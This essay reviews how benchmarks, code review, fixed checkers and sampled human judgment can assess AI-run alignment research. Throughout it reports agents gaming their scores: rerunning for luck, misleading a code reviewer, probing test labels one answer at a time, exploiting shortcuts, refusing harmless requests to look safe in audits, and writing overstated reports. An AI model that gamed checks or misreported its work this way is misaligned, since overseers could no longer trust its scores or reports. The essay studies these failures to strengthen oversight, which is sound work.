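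June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that letting AI write the specifications too can give developers a false sense of security. In the library fine example, an AI that worked out the specification from the code would write that any book more than 7 days late costs $10, and would then correctly prove that the function charges that amount. Children would go on paying fines until somebody who knew the library's policy read the specification.

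## Whether benchmarks can judge automated alignment research

No document sets out exactly what counts as honesty in an AI model, so alignment researchers usually measure it with benchmarks, and AI agents have started to do research that is scored on those benchmarks. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models. The agents found at least one method for each kind.

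Bowkis and colleagues warned that people may approve flawed alignment research because their own judgment is flawed. In another version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen and colleagues reply that their task is comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". In the apparently later version, they instead contrast "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations" with open-ended human judgment. This wording is more accurate, because fallible people chose the benchmarks and fallible models did some of the scoring.

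### Ten failures and one score

For each failure, Chen and colleagues picked a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that showed it. Five automated researchers, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked on the failure for up to 48 hours. Each read what the others had found, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single GPU, and sent the result to a separate program for scoring. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's answers.

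The table shows how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the best method closed.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---:|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it privately knows is false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
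| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
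| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

On a single benchmark, the share of the gap closed is

(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If a model scores 0.6 before training and 0.8 afterwards, the method has closed half of the gap to 1.0. The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks. For example, results of 90%, 90% and 10% average 63%, but their geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 43%. If a method leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline, its overall score is zero, so an agent can't score well by excelling on the easy benchmarks and ignoring a hard one.

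### Tests the agents never saw

Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents. Each held-out benchmark had to test the same mechanism as the ones the agents worked on, but with different material. For deception, the agents worked on tests of lying under pressure. A test of lying on instruction wouldn't have qualified as the held-out benchmark, because a fix for one kind of lying might not help with the other. Some held-out benchmarks were closer to the originals than others. The one for power seeking, for example, used new games from a benchmark the agents were already working on.

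The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out test for all ten failures, but a single held-out test can be misleading. In a side experiment on prompt injection, agents worked on only one benchmark, and Chen and colleagues then ran the winning method on three others. The method closed 71% of the gap on the original benchmark and 69% on InjecAgent, the usual held-out test, but on the other two it closed only 2% of the gap and widened it by 12%. Anyone who had checked only InjecAgent would have concluded that the method worked generally.

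The study's other main test was Petri, an open-source auditing tool. An AI auditor invents a situation that might bring out the failure and talks to the model for one, three or five turns. A judge then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Chen and colleagues had used the held-out benchmarks to choose which leading method to audit, so they treated Petri as the real test. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length, and the methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge, so this test relies on a model's judgment of every conversation.

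For two failures, Chen and colleagues also audited methods from lower down the rankings:

| Method's rank on the benchmarks | Deception rating | Prompt injection rating |
|---|---:|---:|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| 1st percentile | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the median | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The benchmarks separated poor methods from decent ones, but a decent method did about as well in the audit as the top-ranked one. The lowest-ranked deception method had a positive benchmark score and still made the model more deceptive. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods per failure are too few to establish that the gains level off. The small models may also have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn. But on this evidence, a higher score in the top half of the rankings is a poor guide to which model is safer.

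### A comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people for 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The participants had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours per idea. For all seven failures, the agents found a better method than the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. For jailbreaks, the best human idea closed 10% of the gap and the agents closed 67%. For sycophancy, the figures were 12% and 26%. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, and a human researcher cost $150.

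The comparison favors the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human participants submitted a written proposal and never saw a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so partly reflects luck. The scoring also disadvantages anyone with a single attempt, because falling below the baseline on one benchmark reduces the total to zero. For three of the seven failures, every human idea scored zero, either for this reason or because it failed a separate check on the model's general abilities.

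Anthropic's announcement, *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, reports that automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. Those figures seem to come from a chart that compares the average human idea with the average of the agents' best ideas. At least one human idea for deception closed more than half of the gap.

In a further experiment that helps explain the difference, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the human ideas and 30 from the agents' own, and both groups did about equally well. This suggests that the agents' main advantage was being able to try again. It doesn't show that the ideas were equally good, because the agents were free to abandon a human idea after a fair trial. For deception, the best human idea and the best automated method even shared a core mechanism, training the model to give the same answer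 with or without pressure.

### Where people and models still judged

People made many of the judgments behind these scores before the agents started. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures, defined each as a specific behaviour, and chose benchmarks to represent it. For every candidate benchmark they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses, and accepted it only if:

- the labels on those examples were correct;
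- it differed from the other benchmarks for the same failure, for instance in its subject or its method of scoring;
- the responses showed the misbehaviour itself, and not a model that had misunderstood the test;
- it ran within about 30 minutes.

With four to six benchmarks per failure, including the held-out one, this reading comes to perhaps 1,000 to 1,500 examples and as many responses. It made it possible to check many more responses without a person having to read them. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, so if each trained model answered three to five benchmarks of about 200 questions, the models produced about 1 to 1.6 million such responses.

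A sample of 25 examples can easily miss a fault, though. If 5% of a benchmark's labels are wrong, the chance that 25 random examples include none of them is 0.95²⁵, or 28%. If 2% are wrong, the chance is 60%.

Models made further judgments during the runs. Some benchmarks score each answer with a simple rule, but others use a language model to grade free-form text or whole conversations. Replacing the grader also takes judgment. HarmBench, a jailbreak benchmark, normally uses a specially trained model as its grader, but Chen and colleagues substituted a stronger general model after confirming that it reproduced the original grades.

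Claude Opus 4.8 also reviewed each method's code before any training. It rejected methods that used benchmark data, copied a frontier model's answers or generated data with a larger model. This front-loaded design needs per-claim judgment because the score doesn't show how a method achieved its result, and a model trained on leaked test questions would also score well.

A second reviewer compared the code with a short paper the agent had written about its method. The agent had to write the paper before seeing any results, so it couldn't adjust the explanation to fit them. The papers also make the 1,601 methods easier for people to audit, since nobody could rerun them all.

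The code reviewer was the same model as the researchers, so it could share their blind spots. But its task was fairly narrow. Checking whether a program loads a banned dataset is much easier than predicting which research proposal experts will prefer. The best model in *TASTE* predicted this correctly only 60% of the time.

### An 11-point drop that passes

A method can make a model safer by making it worse at everything else. To exclude such methods, Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on college-level knowledge, school mathematics and instruction-following. The instruction-following test used 200 prompts from the IFEval benchmark, and a response counted as correct only if it obeyed every instruction in its prompt. A method failed if the trained model's 95% confidence interval lay entirely below the untrained model's.

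The standard margin of error for a score p on n prompts is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

Suppose the untrained model gets 160 of the 200 prompts right, or 80%. Its margin is 5.5 points, so its interval runs from 74.5% to 85.5%. The table shows what happens to two trained models.

| Score after training | Drop | 95% interval | Result |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 69% | 11 points | 62.6% to 75.4% | Pass |
| 67% | 13 points | 60.5% to 73.5% | Fail |

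The model that scores 69% passes because the top of its interval is just above 74.5%. With 200 prompts, a model fails only if its score drops by at least about 11 points from 85%, 12 from 80% or 13 from 70%. This matches Chen and colleagues' range of roughly 11 to 13 points.

All ten reported methods passed, even though instruction-following fell for each of them in the main runs. It fell by 9.5 to 12 points on five failures (prompt injection, deception, jailbreaks, privacy violation and hallucination).

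Overlapping intervals are weak evidence that nothing has changed. Intervals stop overlapping only when the scores differ by more than the sum of their margins of error, which for the model that fell to 69% is 5.5 + 6.4, or about 12 points. But the errors in two independent scores partly cancel, so the margin of error for their difference is √(5.5² + 6.4²), or a little over 8 points. By that ordinary standard, the model's 11-point drop is statistically significant.

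The two models also answered the same 200 prompts, so researchers could compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose that after training, the model fails 30 prompts it used to pass and passes 8 it used to fail, an 11-point drop. If training had no real effect, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split at least this bad would occur about once in 4,000 times. Ten scores are also unlikely to all fall by chance, although the runs shared prompts and some models.

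The test would need more than 1,000 prompts to detect a 5-point drop with the interval rule. Chen and colleagues kept it small so that the whole capability check could run in minutes for every method. They state that it rules out a collapse but doesn't show that the model's abilities are unchanged. In one version of the paper, they write that the methods "largely" preserve capability. Anthropic announced that the fixes work "without degrading capabilities".

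Anyone can audit the check by redoing the arithmetic, since its rule and the scores are public. The check is enough to support the claim that training didn't wreck the model, but not the stronger claim in the announcement. A reader who saw only ten passes couldn't tell that the check was inadequate for the stronger claim.

### Refusing everything

Chen and colleagues caught a different side effect, the refusal of harmless requests, because they had expected it. In two larger experiments, teams of 12 agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters. This time the agents tried to improve the Petri ratings directly. The easiest way to look safe in such an audit is to refuse more requests, so the researchers rejected any method that made a model refuse harmless ones measurably more often.

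On the smaller model, the best permitted method had a combined score of 21.6, while the highest-scoring method reached 48.0 but failed the refusal check. Increased refusal contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections. Without this check, the agents would have delivered a much less helpful model with more than twice the safety score. But the check worked because somebody had anticipated refusals. Nobody tested whether the methods harmed other abilities, for example translation or long coding projects.

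### One model trains a slightly stronger one

In all these experiments, a strong model was fixing weaker ones. Developers would eventually want a current model to align its successor, so Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to align. Anthropic had given that version some training on alignment-relevant examples, but not most of its usual alignment training. The two models were close in strength, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and the early Opus 158 on an index of general capability.

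Sonnet 5 could write training data but couldn't change the training method. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap with about 2,400 examples, while some published training pipelines for open models use hundreds of thousands or more. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closes 72% of the gap.

The comparison behind this striking result favours Sonnet 5. It had spent 60 hours improving its results on a Petri audit of ten failures, and Chen and colleagues used the same kind of audit to compare it with the released model. Anthropic's full training has to deal with many other problems. Chen and colleagues therefore say the result doesn't directly apply to alignment as a whole.

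### Cheating that people expected, and cheating they didn't

After the main runs, AI monitors reviewed the agents' work and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent called "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Ten attempts involved training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight an agent tried to mislead the code reviewer. Some attempts fell into more than one group. Only one flagged method, a lucky rerun of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

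The true number could be higher, because the monitors count only the cheating they recognise. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent that tried harder to raise its score might tamper with the scoring or pick out favourable runs.

Wen and Kirchner had good reason to expect trouble, because both had worked on an earlier study with more serious cheating. In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. The problem stands in for people who have to supervise an AI more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

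(student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels reaches 80%, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and got 0.23 on predicting which of two chat responses people prefer. Nine agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000.

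The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem:

- On mathematics questions, they noticed that the most common answer was often correct, so they could ignore the weak teacher.
- On coding questions, they ran the programs to see which ones worked.
- They trained with many random seeds and kept the luckiest result.
- They changed one answer at a time and watched the score. On a test with 1,000 questions, each change moves accuracy up or down by 0.1 points, and the direction reveals the correct label.

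None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they patched the tests, the agents found new tricks. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was as low as about ten across hundreds of hours of work.

The agents could answer the coding questions correctly by running the programs, so their scores could be accurate without measuring learning from a weak teacher. Harder test questions didn't expose the problem, because the same shortcuts worked on them. Wen and colleagues concluded that researchers should try the agents' ideas on entirely new datasets. When they did this, the best idea from chat also worked on mathematics and coding, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. They also tried one of the top ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The half-point gain was within the noise, although they suspect that they hadn't drawn a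 strong enough signal from the model.

The August study blocked several of these routes. Its agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they couldn't change one answer at a time. A separate user account held the hidden test data, and the code reviewer checked for benchmark data in the training. The designers could write these rules because the earlier agents' behavior had shown them what to forbid.

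### When the write-up is worse than the number

In Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), a fixed measure worked better than reading the models' write-ups. Epoch asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated the results. The measured gain made the exaggeration obvious, while a reviewer with only the write-ups would have had to detect it from the text.

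This measure also becomes less useful over time. Two newer models did better, though they still didn't fully solve the task. They already knew of the human method, however, so their results are much weaker evidence that they could have invented it.

Reading everything an agent did is not necessarily more reliable than using a benchmark. *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three cases at the organisation Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who read through them often got the wrong impression. But the metrics in those runs also often failed to capture the spirit of the task, and the models sometimes cheated brazenly when told to raise a score.

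Epoch wanted to know how much a training method improves performance, and it could measure that directly. Alignment researchers want to know how a model will behave in use, which is harder to measure because a benchmark for deception samples only a few of the situations in which a model might deceive someone. A fixed measure can expose an exaggerated report in either field, but in alignment an honest report of a real improvement on the benchmark may still mislead readers about how the model will behave in use.

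### When agents write the benchmarks too

Chen and colleagues could study these ten failures because other researchers had already built benchmarks for them. Some other failures are too new to have a benchmark, or were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one, so agents have no score to improve. Harder failures might appear only over days of work, which would make each test slow and expensive.

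As one remedy, Chen and colleagues propose a tool that automatically generates a realistic evaluation for a new failure from a few examples. Wen and colleagues expect designing evaluations to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, because agents can now propose and test ideas cheaply. If they are right, developers will have a strong incentive to have agents design evaluations too.

An agent that writes its own measure can make its task easier, even by accident. In the MIP* = RE project, agents were supposed to prove that a sum equaled a formula, but they defined the sum as that formula. Hambardzumyan and colleagues' agents wrote evaluation code with bugs that produced perfect scores. Developers can reduce the risk by having one agent write and finalize the evaluation before another starts working on the failure. But if both agents run on the same model, they may misunderstand the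 failure in the same way.

People could still read 25 examples and 25 responses from each new benchmark, as Chen and colleagues did. They would know what to look for in a familiar failure such as sycophancy. For a new failure seen in only a few conversations, they could confirm that the benchmark brings out the same behaviour, but they might not notice that it leaves out other forms. A thousand new benchmarks would also mean reading 25,000 examples and 25,000 responses, and agents could write another thousand benchmarks before people finished.

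## Combining fixed rules with human decisions at chosen points

When people can't read everything that AI agents produce, they have to choose what to read. Some researchers therefore treat fixed checks and per-claim judgment as suited to different parts of the same job. Chen and colleagues, for example, added code review to their fixed benchmarks. Human judgment is the scarcest resource, so the remaining problem is to decide where it helps most.

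### Numbers from the wrong experiment

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, tried a fixed rule and a language model on the same evidence. They took papers that nine AI agents had written about open scientific problems, along with the agents' working files, and checked whether each number in a paper came from the experiment it was supposed to describe. Human annotators examined 211 reported results and found no proper source for 53. In 47 of those 53, the number was in the agent's files but described something else. One paper reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the files recorded that score for the baseline.

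The obvious fixed check is to search the files for the number, but this would have accepted 50 of the 53 unsupported results. The researchers' own checker adds two requirements:

1. The words around the number in the paper must be similar enough to the labels on a matching entry in the result files.
2. That match must be better than the best match for any of ten nearby decoy numbers. If the paper reports 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.

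The checker uses decoys because result files can hold thousands of similar entries, so a wrong number may have a plausible match by chance. If 0.4585 matches as well as 0.4583, the match is poor evidence for 0.4583. When the researchers entered numbers they knew to be wrong, the checker certified 1.3% of them, compared with 18.9% when it used only the first requirement. But invented numbers were rare in the real papers. On the labelled results, the checker was right 92% of the time with or without decoys, and it missed 17 correct certifications because of them.

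Alfaqeeh and colleagues set the checker's thresholds before labelling any results. They then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same evidence the annotators had seen.

| Method | Supported results accepted (of 158) | Unsupported results accepted (of 53) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number appears anywhere in the files | 158 | 50 |
| Checker | 78 | 7 |
| Language model | about 150 | 19 |

Certification by the checker is good evidence that a result is supported, but a lack of certification is little evidence against it. Of the 126 results the checker didn't certify, 80 were supported. It often missed these because a sentence reported several numbers or because another entry in the files matched better. The sample also contained more certifiable results than usual, and the checker would certify only about a quarter of the results in a typical set of papers. Certification only establishes where a number came from,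 so a certified result may still come from a bad experiment.

The checker and the model made different mistakes. On 129 results that the researchers hadn't used for tuning, both accepted 52, of which 51 were supported. The model alone accepted another 50, of which 40 were supported. The checker alone certified 5, all unsupported. The numbers are small, but because of these differences, Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend letting the checker certify what it can and having the model sort the rest for human review. A more cautious team could accept only what passes both, leaving people to read the other 77.

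### Four decisions that stay with people

Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose a more general division of labour. They have in mind large batches of AI-written research, such as the 719 mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. An AI agent restates each claim for several tools, such as Lean and the Wolfram Language, and a person makes four decisions:

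1. Before the tools run, the person states the claims, what would count as confirming them, and any interpretation the agent has to follow.
2. After the tools run, the person reviews how the agent read each ambiguous claim. If a reading is wrong, the person restates the claim and starts a new run, and the old one stays on record.
3. An audit compares what the tools checked with what the paper claims. For each mismatch, the person can ask for another attempt, accept it with a label, openly change the claim or stop with a negative verdict.
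4. At the end, the person accepts or rejects the verdicts, decides what to change in the paper, and settles doubtful entries in the record of who decided what.

Published default rules cover everything else. In mathematics, for example, the natural numbers include 0. In statistics, tests are two-sided with a 5% significance threshold unless the plan specifies something else. Because the defaults exist before any tool runs, the agent can't choose whichever reading is easiest to confirm.

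If a claim could be true on one reading and false on another, the agent must check both. One test claim was that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ, for x ≥ 0, is 0.37. The true maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. The Wolfram Language and Lean both refuted the claim that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and proved that it rounds to 0.37. MATLAB couldn't settle either reading. Only the person who made the claim can say which reading they meant, and this takes them a few seconds.

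Eigner and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on claims with two readings, disagreements between tools, or translations that only partly match. They admit that this would miss a claim that every tool misreads in the same way, because the tools would agree. In Tao's inequality, for example, if an agent had turned 3/2 into 1 for every tool, all the tools would have confirmed the wrong statement.

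Shared mistakes are a real danger in their own software, where one AI writes the versions for all the tools. Three translators that each misread 5% of claims would all misread the same claim about once in 8,000 claims if their errors were independent, but once in 20 if they always made the same mistakes.

The audit includes a test that could catch some of these cases by changing one condition or constant at a time and running the check again. Replacing 3/2 with 1 in Tao's Lean statement would have made no difference to the proof, which should have made somebody suspicious. Eigner and colleagues also recommend repeating the audit on a sample of claims with a different model or a human reviewer. They have run only the tool stage, on two short claims, so nobody yet knows how many misreadings the framework would catch or how much human time it would take.

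### When somebody corrects a check

While labelling results, Alfaqeeh and colleagues noticed that their checker was treating copies of an agent's own paper as evidence, so a number could be confirmed by a copy of itself. They excluded those files. This clearly improved the check, but it also meant applying fresh human judgment to a check that was supposed to be finished. If designers can revise a check whenever they dislike its results, they are in effect judging each claim. In this case, the researchers reported the change and made it before drawing a new sample of papers. The checker then certified 29 results from those papers, 27 of them correctly.

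Dating each version of a check prevents people from mistakenly comparing scores from different versions. *WorkBench*, a test of AI agents on office tasks, had faulty answers that its maintainers later corrected. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) reports that GPT-4 scored 49% on the old version and 57% on the new one. Anyone who compared a new model's score on the corrected test with GPT-4's old score would overstate the new model's gain over GPT-4 by eight points.

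Even a correct and well-publicised fix to a benchmark can change its rankings. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) studied corrections to τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service agents. One announced fix to its banking tasks reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise orderings among 17 entries and moved one model from ninth place to a tie for fifth. Liu wants every score labelled with the version that produced it, and every rescoring published with a table of results before and after. The maintainers of τ²-bench published such a table for the banking fix, and later put results from incompatible versions on separate tabs.

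In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) treat rescoring old work as enough only if the question has not changed. In one tax benchmark, the scoring program deleted decimal points, so it read an answer of $259,487.13 as $25,948,713. Xiao and Cai fixed this fault and another in how the program treated answers of zero. Under the new scoring, three models went from 8 or 9 acceptable answers out of 96 to between 87 and 91, and the model that had ranked first came last. The models did not need to answer again, because the questions and the correct answers were the same.

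Another benchmark task left out the tax rates needed to answer it. Adding the rates changes the information a model is given, so the old answers can't count as attempts at the new question. Similarly, Tao's corrected inequality needed a new proof.

Rescoring can also go wrong. When Liu rescored saved τ²-bench conversations about telecom problems, the software misidentified four files and rebuilt the simulation without the customer's tools. The scores in those files fell by 59 to 82 points, but the software printed them as ordinary results. Liu therefore treats rescoring as a new measurement that needs its own checks. When a benchmark has too many faults to repair, its users may be better off abandoning it, as OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified.

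### Correcting a check without knowing whom it helps

Dated versions and careful rescoring don't help if people look for faults only where they dislike the result. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes this problem among experimenters who compare a result with accepted theory, look for bugs if the two disagree, and stop looking once the two agree. Each bug they fix may be real, but the search still favours the expected answer.

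A similar bias appears in *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), which corrects the labels of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that earlier models got wrong. Adding correct answers to the accepted ones raised the best model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. Stricter scoring, which also removed wrong answers from the accepted ones, turned 26% of the original errors into successes and 13% of the original successes into errors. For a model that began with 625 right answers out of 1,000, those rates would add about 98 and remove about 81, a net gain of less than two percentage points. A review of only the failures would have found the 98 new successes but missed the 81 new errors.

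As a remedy, physicists use *blind analysis*, which *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* defines as making a measurement without looking at the answer. In the KTeV experiment, for example, software added a secret constant to the result and randomly kept or reversed its sign. The physicists could then correct their analysis without seeing whether a correction moved the result towards the value they expected. Stanford News (2015) reported that the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter called for wider use of the method outside physics.

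People who maintain a check can similarly decide on a correction before they learn which submissions it affects. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) describes an audit of a benchmark in which models turn questions into database queries. Experts saw only the question, the structure of the database and the benchmark's reference query, and judged whether the reference query was wrong. The researchers committed to a rule for interpreting the verdicts before they had any. The experts also reviewed queries that nobody had flagged, so the audit could find faults there too.

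Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, objects that blinding can keep researchers from fully studying their systematic errors. KTeV's physicists had to reveal the hidden sign early for this reason. Golub also thinks there is little evidence that the bias affects physics. The first objection matters for AI research too, since it is often hard to understand why a check failed without reading the submission that fooled it. A team can partly avoid this problem by having one person investigate the failure and another, who doesn't know whose submission it was, approve the new rule.

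### How many accepted claims to sample

Researchers have reason to complain when a check wrongly rejects their work but seldom complain when it wrongly accepts it, so wrong acceptances can build up unnoticed. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026), correcting such errors cut the overall success rate of four agents from 94.3% to 65.5% and changed which agents led.

People have to read accepted claims to find the false ones among them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that reading only the documents a search returned, however many, can't put a useful upper limit on how many it missed. Likewise, reading only rejected claims can't put a useful upper limit on how many false claims a check accepted.

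The sample also has to be random. Sending experts only the doubtful cases finds errors efficiently but leaves the other cases unchecked. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) used a panel of models to pick out the most contested of 4,917 labels, which experts then decided. The study notes that only sampling can measure errors among the uncontested labels. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, show how to use a model's confidence without the bias of checking only doubtful cases. They divide the model's answers into groups by confidence, sample randomly from every group, and weight each group by its size.

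Suppose a team wants to show that no more than 1% of accepted claims are false. If the true error rate is p, the chance that n randomly chosen claims include no false ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. The team needs enough claims for a clean sample to be unlikely, say 5% or less, if p is as high as 1%:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The team therefore has to send 299 claims to experts, who must find no errors in any of them. Other limits need the following numbers, at the same 95% confidence:

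| Error rate to rule out | Claims to sample, with no errors found |
|---:|---:|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The upper limit is close to 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

Sampling is a good use of scarce judgment because the sample hardly has to grow with the number of accepted claims. At $301 per claim, as in the earlier cost example, judging 299 claims costs about $90,000, while judging all 10,000 costs just over $3 million. But an error rate of 1% would still mean 100 false claims among the 10,000, and sampling wouldn't identify which ones. If a whole project depends on one theorem, somebody should read its statement even if the theorem isn't in the random sample.

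The calculation has conditions that are easy to break:

- The team must choose the sample size in advance. If it keeps sampling until the results look good, it needs a different calculation, as *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) warns.
- If the experts find one error in 299 claims, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. Fixing that claim doesn't make the sample clean, and a repaired check needs a new sample.
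- The claims must be independent. In *VeRA* (2026), experts found no errors in 220 accepted mathematics questions. The limit was 1.4% if each of the 209 newly generated variants counted separately. But variants in the same family shared a program for computing the answer, so one bug could spoil several, and counting each of the 149 families once raised the limit to 2.0%.
- The sample must represent the claims that the team wants to rely on. If a stronger model starts to submit work, a clean sample from its predecessor may no longer be a good guide.

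### If the experts miss errors

The calculation also assumes that experts recognise an error when they see one, which is doubtful for research on which experts often disagree. Suppose they catch a share s of the false claims they read. A clean sample then limits only the rate of errors they would notice, so the limit on the true rate is

(limit from the sample) / s.

If experts catch half of all errors, 299 clean verdicts rule out only a true error rate above 2%. If they catch one in ten, as in the earlier example of subtle errors, the same 299 verdicts rule out only a rate above about 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% would take 2,995 clean verdicts. If they never recognise a certain kind of error, no sample of their verdicts can show that it is rare.

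People can be unreliable even on simple questions. One of Alfaqeeh and colleagues' annotators relabelled 20 results without seeing the first labels, and gave 15 of them the same label. All five changes were towards finding that the number came from the wrong source, so the annotator had probably been too generous the first time. The task was only to trace a number to a file, which is much easier than deciding whether an argument is sound.

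Using an AI judge instead doesn't remove the need for experts, because people still have to measure how often the judge is wrong. Choi and colleagues compared this approach with having people check a random sample of answers directly. They tested 56 pairings of one model judging another on multiple-choice questions. Even under favourable assumptions, the AI judge reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6.

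A team can estimate s by mixing claims with planted errors into the sample and counting how many the experts catch. This works for the kinds of error the team knows how to plant, so it is least informative about the unfamiliar mistakes a stronger AI researcher might make.
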